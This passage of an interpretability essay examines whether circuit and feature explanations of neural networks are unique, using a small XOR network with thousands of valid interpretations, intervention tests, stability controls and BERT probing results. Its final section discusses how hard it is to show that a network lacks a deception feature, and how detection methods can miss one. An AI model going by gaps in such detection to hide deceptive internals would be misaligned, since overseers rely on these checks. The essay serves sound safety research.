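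Joshi and colleagues also argue against relying on usefulness alone. Steering vectors, model edits and classifiers that worked in tests have often failed on new kinds of input. They think a uniqueness theorem helps because it lists the assumptions to check before deployment. This is a good reason to want the theorem, but a unique description can still fail in new settings. In the earlier regression example, every run fits the same line to the curve y = x² between 0 and 1. At x = 2, that line gives 1.83, but the true value is 4. Joshi and colleagues treat transfer to new settings as a separate question from uniqueness.

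Their account seems the most useful of the four because it explains why the others can be partly right. A published list of a network's concepts needs much more agreement between runs than a classifier does if someone tests the classifier before each use.

### One small network with thousands of explanations

Better training may never find a single correct description. The strongest evidence for this comes from Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is so small that they could list and test all its possible explanations.

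They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the task alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then searched for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

A made-up network shows how the same neurons can have two interpretations. Let x and y each be 0 or 1, and let two neurons compute h₁ = x + y and h₂ = max(0, x + y − 0.5). The output is 3h₁ − 4h₂.

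| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Two readings fit every input. If h₁ counts as "on" from 1 upwards and h₂ only at 1.5, then h₁ computes OR, h₂ computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". If h₁ counts as on only at 2 and h₂ from 0.5 upwards, then h₁ computes AND and h₂ computes OR.

An intervention can show whether h₁ is the OR gate or the AND gate. Suppose we give the network one input of 1 but force h₁ to 0. The output falls from 1 to −2, which we can count as 0. This should happen if h₁ is the OR gate. If h₁ is the AND gate, it was already off, so the output should have stayed at 1. Joshi and colleagues make the same point with two iron filings that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet because only one is magnetised.

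Interventions did not show which algorithm the real network was using. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could carry out the steps of either one. They tested each candidate by giving the neurons the values they would have on another input and checking whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. In all, 159 candidates passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

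These totals overstate the disagreement because they can include both a circuit and the same circuit with a spare connection, or the same algorithm in two overlapping groups of neurons. But duplicates cannot explain how two different algorithms both got perfect scores. The two explanations may not conflict, since the same network can track the steps of both algorithms at once. Both would then be acceptable, but neither would be the network's one true algorithm. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations with different basic quantities and identical predictions.

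As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Preferring the simplest interpretations still left more than one.

Results from language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst must make and found that its circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence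 in its answer was low and less common when it was high. So the problem extends beyond toy networks, but its size depends on the behaviour and on how researchers compare circuits.

### Whether a stable description is meaningful

The XOR network also shows why stability is not enough. A program that checks the candidate explanations in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fits perfectly will return the same explanation every time, even though thousands of others fit equally well.

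Runs can agree because they all reflect the network, or because they share something else. Earlier examples of the second cause include starting weights that training barely changes, SKILLEVAL's fixed labels, and a loss that favours a "blue square" feature in every run. In the extreme case, a fixed list of random directions would be identical in every run and reflect nothing about the network.

Researchers can find out where agreement comes from by changing these shared elements one at a time. They can retrain from new starting weights or use a second, independently made set of labels. Changing the sparsity rule or dictionary size can reveal a preference built into the loss. The random-network control shows how much of the agreement depends on what the network learned.

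A description can pass all these tests and still not describe something the network uses. Joshi and colleagues discuss the language model BERT, from which a simple classifier can read a word's part of speech with over 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information that such classifiers rely on, BERT's language modelling hardly suffered. Any competent classifier will find this information, but BERT seems to depend on it very little.

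Positive evidence that stable axes mean something has to come from a test in which other axes could have done as well. Nelson and colleagues ran such a test on a model of microscope images of cells. They whitened the model's representation, then rotated it to either the axes that ICA found or random axes. Both versions contain the same information, but the classifier they used splits the data on one coordinate at a time, so well-placed axes help it. It had to recognise cells with one altered gene in experimental batches that it had not seen in training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ICA axes beat the random ones for all six genes, by 0.023 to 0.043. The gain is modest, but it would not have appeared if the ICA axes were only a convention.

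### What each kind of claim needs

| Claim | What must agree between runs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A named coordinate ("this model is weak at algebra") | The coordinate itself | Evidence that the name fits |
| A distance ("these two models are similar") | The distances | A rule that fixes how coordinates may stretch or mix |
| A prediction ("this model will answer correctly") | The individual predictions | Success on the kind of input where people will use it |
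| An intervention ("this direction makes the model refuse") | The effect, if the claim is about the network and not one saved direction | Tests on new inputs and against random directions |
| An absence ("this network has no feature for deception") | The absence, over many runs | Evidence that the method would have found the feature |

A named coordinate needs the most agreement, because even a small rotation mixes it with others. One way to test the name is to compare systems that should differ on that coordinate. Arda and colleagues compared 81 language models with versions trained to follow instructions. Of SKILLEVAL's 100 skill scores, 14 differed significantly. Eleven of those rose, most of them for skills in following instructions. The names would lead us to expect this, but plain benchmark accuracy might have shown it too. A harder test would train a model on one skill and check that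 its score rises more than those of other skills from the same benchmark.

A rotation preserves distances, but a linear map that stretches the space changes them, so a researcher should whiten both runs first. The researcher can then list the distance between every pair of language models in each run and correlate the two lists. This requires no fitted rotation, so unrelated runs should score about zero. However, whitening gives weak, noisy directions as much influence as strong ones.

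Prediction does not require coordinates to match across runs. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier works equally well after any invertible linear map of the coordinates, since a straight boundary stays straight. If two runs give different probabilities for the same question, a researcher can average them and report the spread. Averaging the runs' unaligned coordinates would produce meaningless numbers.

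How much agreement between runs an intervention needs depends on what it is meant to change. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual coordinate. A claim about the network also requires finding the matching direction or subspace in a second run and checking that it has the same effect. A claim that a mechanism is the only one requires a search for alternatives as well.

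A feature's absence is the hardest thing to establish, and some of the most important safety claims depend on it. If a feature fails to appear in nine runs, its true recurrence rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% takes 59 runs without the feature. Even then, every run may have missed it for the same reason, such as training text that never activated it or an SAE that splits the concept into many pieces. The researcher therefore needs a positive control, such as a concept of similar rarity that the network is known to represent. If the method misses that concept too, its failure to find a deception feature is no evidence that the network lacks one.
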